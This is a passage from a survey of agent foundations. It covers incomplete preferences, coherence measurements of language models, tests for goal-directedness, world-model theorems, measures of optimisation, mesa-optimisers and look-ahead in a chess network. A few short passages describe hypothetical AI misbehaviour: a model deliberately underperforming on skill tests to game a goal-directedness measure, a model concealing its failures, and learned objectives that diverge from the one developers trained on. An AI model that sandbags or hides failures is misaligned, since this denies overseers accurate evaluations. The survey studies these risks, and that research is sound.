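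Petersen (2023) proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent compares whole plans, discards any that are strictly worse than another, and breaks ties by avoiding plans that were worse than some alternative available earlier. He shows that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he extends the result to decisions under uncertainty. Without the condition about earlier alternatives, an agent that reasons backwards in the standard way can still end up with something worse than it could have had.

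A subtler worry is that the rule removes the preference gaps it was meant to protect. After turning down A+, the agent reliably picks B over A, as though it preferred B. If enough choices had this effect, the agent would end up behaving like one with complete preferences. Petersen compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule chose its direction arbitrarily. He proves limits on this effect for decision trees that have no chance events and whose structure the agent doesn't know in advance. If no new options appear, the agent fills none of its preference gaps, and if some do, the number of options it can't rank against each other limits how far the process can go. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this just moves the whole problem to the start, where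 the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had a ranking. That accurately describes any single run, but the agent had no preference between A+ and B when it first chose, and making either option a dollar better or worse would not have given it one.

So an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable, but this doesn't show that capable agents will have them. A designer who can build Petersen's agent could also pick one complete ranking and build a maximiser, which would avoid dominated strategies without any special rule.

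### Markets and contracts

Wentworth arrived at incomplete preferences by studying financial markets. He argued in 2019 that a market need not maximise a utility function, even though it leaves few sure profits for outsiders to take. A market's behaviour depends on which traders are rich, which in turn depends on its history, so two markets with the same traders and the same goods can respond differently to the same offer. A market also won't move from one distribution of wealth to another by voluntary trade, since whoever stood to lose would refuse. He therefore suggested modelling agents as committees of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto.

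In 2023 he changed his mind, after Soares persuaded him that such a committee misses possible gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain why with the example of a pizza they must share. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 2, 3 and 1 to Wentworth, and 1, 2 and 3 to Lorell. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, Wentworth vetoes the swap, and if they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, Lorell does. These vetoes can't be treated as indifference, because if mushroom were equal to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, mushroom would also be equal to pepperoni, which both prefer.

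Wentworth and Lorell can sign a contract before any offers arrive. Wentworth agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth loses 1 from each swap of the first kind and gains 2 from each of the second, while Lorell gains 2 from the first and loses 1 from the second. If the second kind happened three times as often as the first, Lorell would lose overall, so they decide at random which vetoes to waive, with odds that keep anchovy as common as before. The only effect is then to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them want. When both waivers apply, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so it has a utility function.

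This shifts the argument from exploitation to missed opportunities. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character who speaks for MIRI's position concedes that being impossible to pump for money isn't enough to give a system a utility function. The system must also never pass up free money, which is a much stronger demand. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have rigorously proved that contracts will meet this demand. In their model, committee members look ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade, and they must agree on how likely each offer is. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent, and Wentworth and Lorell reply that somebody could then earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. Nobody seems to have collected this fee, which may mean that such contracts are expensive or that traders disagree too much about the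 odds. Either obstacle could be smaller inside a single AI system.

An agent with foresight also has less need of the contract. If Petersen's agent knew which offers were coming, it would go from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni without signing anything, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It would then look much like a maximiser. When an agent can randomise between plans, any plan that no alternative improves on for both committee members maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Whether the agent has those weights before it picks a plan is still disputed. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to build agents that accept shutdown.

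### The evidence from AI models

These arguments don't establish how coherent present AI models are. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure this by asking language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and testing whether a single utility function could fit the answers. They also checked whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. They report that models appear to form more coherent values as they become more capable.

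A model that answered at random would produce a cycle among three options a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice are cycles. A model that does much better has some stable ranking in its answers, but that ranking may not be the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions, and a model that accurately predicted how a typical person ranks outcomes would also pass a consistency test. Stated choices may not match what a model does with tools and a budget. And if the only permitted answers are "A" and "B", the test can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To help tell them apart, a tester could slightly improve one of two closely matched options, as Thornley does with a dollar, and see whether the model's choice changes.

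In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They divide a model's error into *bias*, the part that is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts, so that error = bias² + variance. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction. They reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal should fail consistently, whereas a "hot mess" should fail differently each time.

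They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. They also split the attempts at each science question and software repair into a shorter and a longer half to control for difficulty, since longer tasks tend to be harder. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

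In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step, and found that variance made up more of the error as the networks grew. They conclude that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

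That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. For the software repairs, they scored error as the squared distance from passing every test. Suppose a model passes a test on half its attempts. Its error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. If its pass rate rises to 90%, its error falls to 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, and its error-incoherence rises to 90%. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so better models can score as more incoherent just by failing less often. The finding about length is safer, because the longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate.

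A model can also have high bias without a hidden goal, for example if it gets a chemical fact wrong in the same way every time. Conversely, a model with a constant goal of concealing its failures might use a different method on each attempt, and a measure that compared its outputs with the correct ones could record much of that as variance. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence, so a developer who pools the results of many runs may get a steadier system than the model alone. Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still act incoherently in a task of several hundred steps.

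### What training selects for

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence pushes agents towards goals without guaranteeing that they will have any, which is a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. Training might provide such a push. When developers reward a model only for finishing a long task, a policy that undoes its own work gets less reward than one that doesn't, so gradient descent shifts the model towards the second. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem covers this situation, where all the value comes at the end. Their result also holds approximately, so a policy that scores close to the best achievable can have only small inconsistencies in how it values the outcomes it can reach.

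Training pushes a model towards consistency only where inconsistency lowers its reward, and a preferential gap handled by Thornley's rule may never lower it. Developers also reward models for how they work, for instance for following instructions and being honest. Such rewards arrive at every step, and the toy theorem is trivial when they are unrestricted. A model could become very good at long tasks and still treat some of its rules as constraints that it never trades off against results.

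We can still predict that the more a developer selects for distant results, and the less for anything else, the more the system will act as if it had a consistent ranking of those results. The ranking may be incomplete, and it covers only results that training made the system choose between. It also need not be the ranking the developer intended, since the game agent that always ran to the right had a consistent preference too.

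## How can one tell whether a system is an agent, and what it wants?

If developers could work out which outcomes a system consistently prefers, they could check whether they intended those outcomes. To do this, they need a test that works even when nobody wrote down the system's goals, if it has any. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and the example of a thermostat shows how they differ.

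Suppose a thermostat turns its output on when a room is below 20°C and off when it is above. With a heater attached, it keeps the room close to 20°C. Levine considers wiring the same thermostat to an air conditioner. In a cold room it turns on the cooling, the room gets colder, and the cooling stays on. The thermostat follows the same rule, but it now drives the room away from the temperature it seemed to be aiming for.

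### Goals that help to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the *intentional stance* and contrasted it with the *physical stance*, which predicts from the laws of physics. Newton's laws predict the parabolic path of a falling stone better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. The network that picks AlphaGo's moves is a long list of weights that look arbitrary, so an observer can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses these cases and, like Dennett, treats the thermostat as borderline, because the rule "switch on below 20°C" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room at 20°C".

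After the rewiring, "it wants the room at 20°C" predicts the thermostat's behaviour badly unless we add that the thermostat falsely believes it controls a heater. With that addition, the description predicts every switch correctly, but so does one in which the thermostat has a true belief about what it controls and wants to keep the room away from 20°C. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies such "as-if" agency, treating even a thermostat as worth attention whether or not it is truly an agent. It notes that the formal conditions for attributing consistent beliefs to a system are relatively weak.

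A harder problem for the intentional stance is that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how well the observer can predict its physical behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes the intentional stance as appropriate when it improves on the predictions of the physical stance. By that standard, someone who could calculate the path of every atom in a human body would have to conclude that people are not agents, because the intentional stance would not improve their predictions.

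Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a contest between two explanations. A *device* is a rule that gives an output for each input, while an *agent* acts to maximise some utility function, apart from errors. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible devices, and G its probability averaged over possible agents. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

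P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured "device" over "agent" by more than 200 million to one, and heading straight for a balloon favoured "agent" by about 940 to one. Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away favoured "agent" by almost 100,000 to one, because a device would hardly ever have got there by accident.

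We can apply the same formulas to ten thermostat readings, five below 20°C and five above. The device explanation has two unknowns, how likely the thermostat is to switch on when it is cold and how likely it is to switch on when it is warm. The chance of five identical responses is 1/6 in each case, so D = 1/36. The agent explanation, with 20°C as the goal, has one unknown, the error rate. The chance of ten correct choices is 1/11, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 77%. If 20°C is one of ten candidate goals and the others fit badly, the probability falls to about 25%, so this probability depends on how many goals the observer considers.

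Suppose we now attach the air conditioner, and the weather again produces five cold readings and five warm ones. All ten choices are wrong, but the result is still 77%, because Orseau and colleagues treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With two actions, that makes ten wrong choices exactly as probable as ten right ones.

If the list of devices includes every possible computer program, one of those programs simulates agents, so the evidence can favour "agent" over "device" only by a fixed factor, however long the observer watches. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether a test of this type can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent.

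MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a chosen utility function, they consider policies that achieve a given average utility and are otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets how strongly such a policy π_β favours actions with high utility. For one decision between k actions,

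MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/k)].

The score measures how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse must choose between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy assigns its choices an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

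The thermostat with the heater also scores 0.69 per decision, and so does the one with the air conditioner, because β can be negative and a policy that always defeats a goal is as predictable as one that always serves it. MacDermott and colleagues note this property, argue that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and suggest giving it a negative score if one prefers. That gives the rewired thermostat −0.69, which accurately describes its effect on the room but doesn't explain why it has that effect.

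To address the earlier puzzle that every behaviour maximises some utility function, MEG measures goal-directedness only towards variables that the tester chooses, such as the position of the cheese. The tester leaves out the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards those. It would therefore be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and may be misleadingly low if the tester leaves out the one that the system actually pursues.

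The score also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, it is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A tester can therefore find evidence of a system's long-term plans in its short-term behaviour. But the result also means that a high score for an outcome doesn't show that the system wants that outcome for its own sake.

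### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A test that looks only at what a system does may class the rock as an agent, since it blocks the pipe as well as any engineer could.

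Their procedure is a series of experiments. The experimenter changes how one variable works without changing how the others work, lets the system learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes. If it does, the experimenter disconnects the system's action from all its effects and tries again. An agent would now have no reason to respond, so any remaining response has some other cause. Finally, the experimenter disconnects the changed variable from its own effects. If the system still responds to the variable, it is one of the system's goals. Otherwise, it is only a means to one.

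In their example, a mouse on ice moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by choosing right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse changes direction. It also changes direction if the ice starts sending it the wrong way more than half the time. It doesn't change direction if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The cheese is therefore the goal and the position is a means, a distinction that MEG can miss.

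The thermostat fails this test because it follows the same rule whether its output heats or cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

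That result is awkward for safety work, since a finished policy can steer very competently, and do harm, in the environment it was trained for. It is also unclear how to apply the test to a language model. Its weights no longer change, but if it reads that someone has swapped two buttons, it may well press the other one. Whether the model has adapted its policy or applied the same policy to a new observation depends on how the experimenter divides up the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on this choice. Their algorithm also merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, which is clearly a mistake.

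Still, Kenton and colleagues have already used their definition to correct a safety analysis. Earlier researchers had proposed scoring a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past clicks. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By their definition, this recommender can be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

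### Goals as expected observations

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, describes a goal as a probability distribution g over the observations an agent would like to receive. An observation's *surprise* is −log g(x), which is large for observations that g makes improbable. The agent picks a policy π with a low *expected free energy*, which Levine writes as

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t).

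The first sum is the surprise the agent expects from its observations x_t. The second is the information it expects those observations to give about the hidden state of the world, z_t. Without the second sum, the agent would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, with log g(x_t) as the utility of each observation.

Suppose the thermostat's g assigns 90% probability to a reading close to 20°C and 10% to all other readings together. The surprisal, −ln g, is 0.11 for a reading close to 20°C and 2.30 for any other. If, in the thermostat's world model, its output warms the room, its rule keeps the expected surprisal low. Active inference describes the rewired thermostat as an agent with the same goal and a false world model. An agent that was unsure whether it controlled a heater or an air conditioner would infer from the room getting colder that it controlled an air conditioner, and would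 turn it off.

This separates a wrong belief from a wrong goal, which neither MEG nor the contest between agents and devices does. But the theory assumes the world model and the goal rather than inferring them from behaviour. An observer free to choose both can describe nearly anything, including the rock in the pipe, as an active predictor.

Critics have also objected that a creature that minimised surprise would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that the creature compares its observations with its goal rather than with its own predictions, and that it values information. This answers the objection, but the goal distribution then serves as a utility function. The information term can also mislead, because it rewards learning about any part of the hidden state, useful or not, and so predicts curiosity even in a system that cares only about the temperature.

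### What competence requires

None of these tests can assign a goal to the rewired thermostat without an assumption about its beliefs. Researchers have separately studied how much an observer can infer about a system's beliefs from its success. In 1970, W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, and people often cite the title as though it were the theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function can be trivial. For example, in a room that is always too cold, a heater stuck on regulates perfectly and counts as a model of the room.

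Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that succeed in many altered environments. An agent's *regret* is the utility it loses by not following the best available policy. A *causal model* specifies which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts both correlations and the results of interventions. They show that in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local changes to the environment, its behaviour determines the exact causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes.

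The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly predicting whether a room will be warm an hour after an experimenter turns on an unfamiliar machine. In a known share α of trials, the experimenter keeps the room cold. If the machine warms the room with probability p in the other trials, the chance of a warm room is (1 − α)p, and the agent should switch its answer from "warm" to "cold" when this falls to one half. If the agent switches at α = 0.375, its behaviour implies that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with other mixtures of interventions recovers the remaining probabilities in the model.

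An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, the estimate of p in this example could be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that the error generally grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. An agent could therefore use what it must learn to pursue one goal robustly just as well to pursue another.

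The assumptions are demanding. The observer must know the utility function, and the agent must know which change has taken place and cope with changes to every variable. The agent's choice also must not affect the other variables that determine its utility, which suits a forecaster but not a robot that moves things around.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, remove the last restriction. Their agent acts in a finite world that it can observe completely, and receives goals made of up to n steps that it has to complete in order. They don't assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, only that the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent's policy, then

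|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error therefore shrinks like 1/√n. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds half as often as the best agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101 and at most 0.01 when n = 10,001. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best, the error is still at most 0.1 when n = 501.

The method again relies on forced choices. We might have an agent repeat an action 100 times, with a goal it can achieve either by getting a certain result at most k times or by getting it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options. If its choice flips when k is around 80, its behaviour implies that the result has a probability of about 0.8. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that badly violated the theorem's assumption of competence.

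The guarantee is weak for rare events, which often matter most for safety. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.5, the error can be as large as 0.006, six times P. The agent could know nothing of a one-in-a-thousand disaster and still meet the standard. A second theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even an optimal policy puts no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

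Richens and colleagues left open what happens when agents see only part of their environment. Aran Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, answered this in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which also allows agents to act randomly and to fail at some tasks, as long as their average regret is low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem in similar directions. Nayebi's *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (2026) explains the main idea in terms of bets. Two situations may look identical now, even though earlier events make an outcome likely in one and unlikely in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't preserve the difference must bet the same way in both.

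For example, suppose the outcome has a 90% chance in one situation and a 10% chance in the other, both situations are equally common, and a correct bet earns 1. Each wrong choice of bet lowers expected earnings by 0.8. An agent that can't distinguish the situations chooses wrongly half the time, so its average regret is 0.4. An agent with an average regret of only 0.04 chooses wrongly in at most 5% of cases, so its memory must distinguish the two situations nearly all the time.

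Nayebi agrees that one-step goals need no world model and uses a thermostat as the example. Keeping a room at 20°C requires only a rule that reacts to the current temperature, so the thermostat's success is not evidence that it has a model of what the heater does.

### Where the model is

The phrase "contains a world model" can suggest more than the theorems prove. Richens and colleagues show that someone could reconstruct the environment's probabilities from a policy. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, although nothing in the table would look like a model or predict anything. Levine makes the same point about Richens and Everitt's result, which does not show how the model is represented inside the agent, or whether it is represented there at all.

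Nayebi's argument does support a conclusion about an agent's internals, because if an agent responds differently to the same observation, something in its memory must differ. But an engineer can't use the theorem to work out which numbers in a network to look at. Nayebi also proves that if two agents solve the same tasks with no more internal structure than they need, each one's internal states can be translated into the other's, but the translation may be arbitrarily complicated.

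The extraction methods also assume that the goal is known. If it isn't, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model, just as it fits many combinations of goal and degree of rationality. The rewired thermostat could want 20°C and misunderstand its wiring, or it could understand its wiring and want to avoid 20°C. This is a serious gap for safety researchers, because an AI system's goal is usually what they are uncertain about.

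### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers who measure language models mostly avoid this gap by giving the model a goal and seeing how well it does. One such measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in November 2026 that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. This shows how much a model can do, but a model might fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard.

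*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goal-directedness from capability by measuring a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. In an invented example, a model's separate skills should let it score 80 points on a combined task where random choices score 20. If it scores 65, it has gained 45 of the 60 points within its reach, so a simple measure would put its goal-directedness at 75%. A model that scores only 40 is fully goal-directed if its skills allow no more than that. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most of these models, which are now well over a year old, were not fully goal-directed.

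A model could also fall short on this measure because it lacks the skill of combining its other skills. A model could also manipulate the measure by deliberately doing badly when testers measure its separate skills, which would later make it appear to be trying as hard as it could. Since the testers supply the goal, a high score means that the model works hard at what they asked for, but doesn't show whether it has any aims of its own.

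*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry that a lack of ability can look like a lack of purpose, and combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. The researchers altered one agent's tasks in controlled ways. Its behaviour held up when they transformed a task without making it harder, and when reaching the goal required intermediate steps. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. A system that firmly represented its goal should ignore such cues, so their effect is some evidence that the agent was partly responding to what goals usually look like.

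They also trained *probes*, small programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, to see whether information about the goal was present before and after the agent reasoned about its next move. Probes address the question the theorems leave open, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. Showing that would require changing the internal activity and checking that the agent's behaviour changes to match. Other researchers have done this with a network trained on the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt recount that when those researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered position.

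## What is optimisation, and when does a system do it?

Safety researchers worry about goals combined with optimisation, because a goal that a network represents but can't bring about does no harm. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki entry from Alex Altair's research group, describes optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and adds that researchers haven't agreed on exactly what this means.

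### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a number for it. Rank every possible state from best to worst, and find the share of states that are at least as good as the one the system reached. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of states at least as good), in bits.

A result in the best half scores 1 bit, and a one-in-a-million result scores about 20. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements and only one is solved, so solving it scores about 65 bits.

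The calculation needs a preference order. A cube that is one turn from solved scores 0 bits if the order only distinguishes solved from unsolved, because every arrangement is at least as good as an unsolved one. It scores 61 bits if arrangements are ranked by the number of turns still needed, because only 19 are at least as good (the solved one and the 18 that are one turn from it).

It also needs a baseline distribution, which is how likely each state would be if nothing were optimising. The figure of 65 bits assumes a baseline in which all arrangements are equally likely. But if a child picks up a cube that is one turn from solved and makes a random turn, the chance of solving it is 1 in 18, so relative to that baseline the solved cube represents only about 4.2 bits.

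If an observer can choose the preference order freely, any outcome can score well, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimisation if the preference order ranks that exact sequence first. Yudkowsky's answer is again to attribute a goal only where doing so shortens the description of what happens.

One reader of the essay also pointed out that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so a program that solves the cube in a millisecond and a person who takes a month both get 65 bits. Dovetail deals with this by reserving "power" for bits per unit of time, just as power in physics is energy per unit of time. Another reader objected to using the score as evidence that an optimiser exists. If every possible optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a random outcome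 would score that well only once in 1,024 tries.

Daniel Filan objects that a bottle cap would score highly on this measure. The cap keeps water in a state that would be very unusual if the water were free to leave. If each molecule in half a litre had an even chance of being inside or outside the bottle, the cap would score more than 10²⁵ bits, far more than the cube.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott asked whether optimisation could get a standard measure, as information did from Claude Shannon. Shannon's measure depends on a probability distribution, which a telephone engineer can estimate by counting messages. Measuring optimisation also requires a distribution, over the ways the world would have gone without a particular optimiser, but nobody can estimate that one by counting.

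### Recovering from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) looks at how a system responds to disturbances rather than how improbable its final state is. An *optimising system* tends to move towards a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way. The bottle cap fails this test because the water starts inside the bottle, so the basin is no larger than the target, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return.

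One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the program's current estimate while it is running, it can still reach √2, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin of attraction has an edge, but includes every number the computer can store in this one. That is too broad, because changing the estimate to −1 makes the program converge to −√2, and changing it to 100 makes the steps overshoot and the estimate diverge.

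A marble in a bowl counts as an optimising system because it comes to rest at the lowest point wherever it starts and however someone flicks it. It is a weak one, since a matchstick glued across the slope could stop it. A system that also includes a robot programmed to get the marble to the bottom can cope with matchsticks, so Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The robot also introduces weaknesses, because changing one bit of its memory might disable it or reverse its goal. Colliding billiard balls don't count as an optimising system, since moving one of them changes where they all stop.

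A living cell is a harder case because its target set is difficult to state. If a bacterium's surroundings become saltier, it loses water, then takes in or makes other molecules until it has restored the balance. Too much salt kills it, so its basin has an edge. But a healthy bacterium grows and divides instead of settling down, so an observer could choose either a narrow range of internal chemistry or a dish full of bacteria as the target. Flint also asks how small a change would give a system a new target. For a tree, someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once, while a bacterium needs only one such edit. Companies use this kind of edit to get bacteria to make human insulin.

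For a chess program, the system has to include the board and the opponent, and the target set is the positions in which the program has won. If we remove one of the program's pawns at the start, a strong program still beats an average player, but it may no longer beat another strong program. The same program can therefore be part of an optimising system against one opponent and not against another. The program is easy to retarget, because reversing the sign of its evaluation makes it play to lose.

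Flint holds that only the whole system optimises, and so would not ask whether the chess program is itself the optimiser. Filan had asked whether a person's liver optimises their income, since they would earn nothing without it, and Flint replies that this question has no answer. That reply is sensible for livers but less helpful to someone testing an AI model, who has the model but not the world it will work in. Flint's account also has a milder form of the baseline problem, because calling a target set "small" requires some way to measure sets of configurations.

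### Selecting and steering

Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A *selection* process generates candidates, scores them and outputs the best one it finds, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. A *control* process acts directly on the world and gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies a single path, and each turn limits the turns it can make next.

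Yudkowsky's measure in bits suits selection, because the candidates are explicit and anyone can compare the output with one picked at random. To score the missile, we have to imagine the paths it didn't take and decide what counts as an unguided flight. Flint's definition suits control better, because it concerns what happens in the world after a disturbance.

A thermostat controls temperature without selecting among options. A chess program both selects and controls, since it searches through imaginary games to choose moves in a real one. A plan chosen this way can score well in the program's world model and still fail in reality. For example, a delivery drone with a bad map might choose the route that scores best out of a million and end up in the middle of a highway.

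Demski had no precise version of the distinction between selection and control, and thought some cases were hard to place. A gambler who chooses among slot machines has the same options on every turn, as in selection, but has to pay for every try. Demski counted this as control.

### Mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) restricts the word "optimiser" to systems that search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A table of perfect chess moves would not qualify, because it does not search, even if it played exactly like a program that does. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the trained model is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from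 the one its developers trained it on.

Hubinger explained the choice in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He said that when a model searches a large space of options, it selects strongly for whatever satisfies its criterion, so it is very important that the criterion is right. This is the same worry as in Goodhart's law, except that the intensive search happens inside the trained model.

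Demski doubted that the restriction was right. Plants have no obvious internal target and don't seem to search, yet they achieve complicated things in many environments. A trained model like this might be severely misaligned, although it wouldn't plan a betrayal in advance. The game agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin shows that a model can pursue the wrong thing with little internal search.

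### Look-ahead in a chess network

The definition concerns internal structure, so researchers have to look inside networks to apply it. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied only the network, which takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

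For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its internal activity for one square, at one layer, with the activity from the altered board. The square where Leela's piece would land on its *next* turn, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing the activity there at layer 10 lowered the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's own square, the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had, on average, less than a third of that effect in log-odds.

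They also found a component that carries information back from the later move to the earlier one. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to about 18% or less. A simple probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in puzzles that require it. But a system can look ahead along one line of play without comparing it with others, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for such comparisons. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, although the network's behaviour varied a lot between positions.

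*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined whether Leela plays the moves that its look-ahead finds. The researchers worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. The earlier tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. But 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

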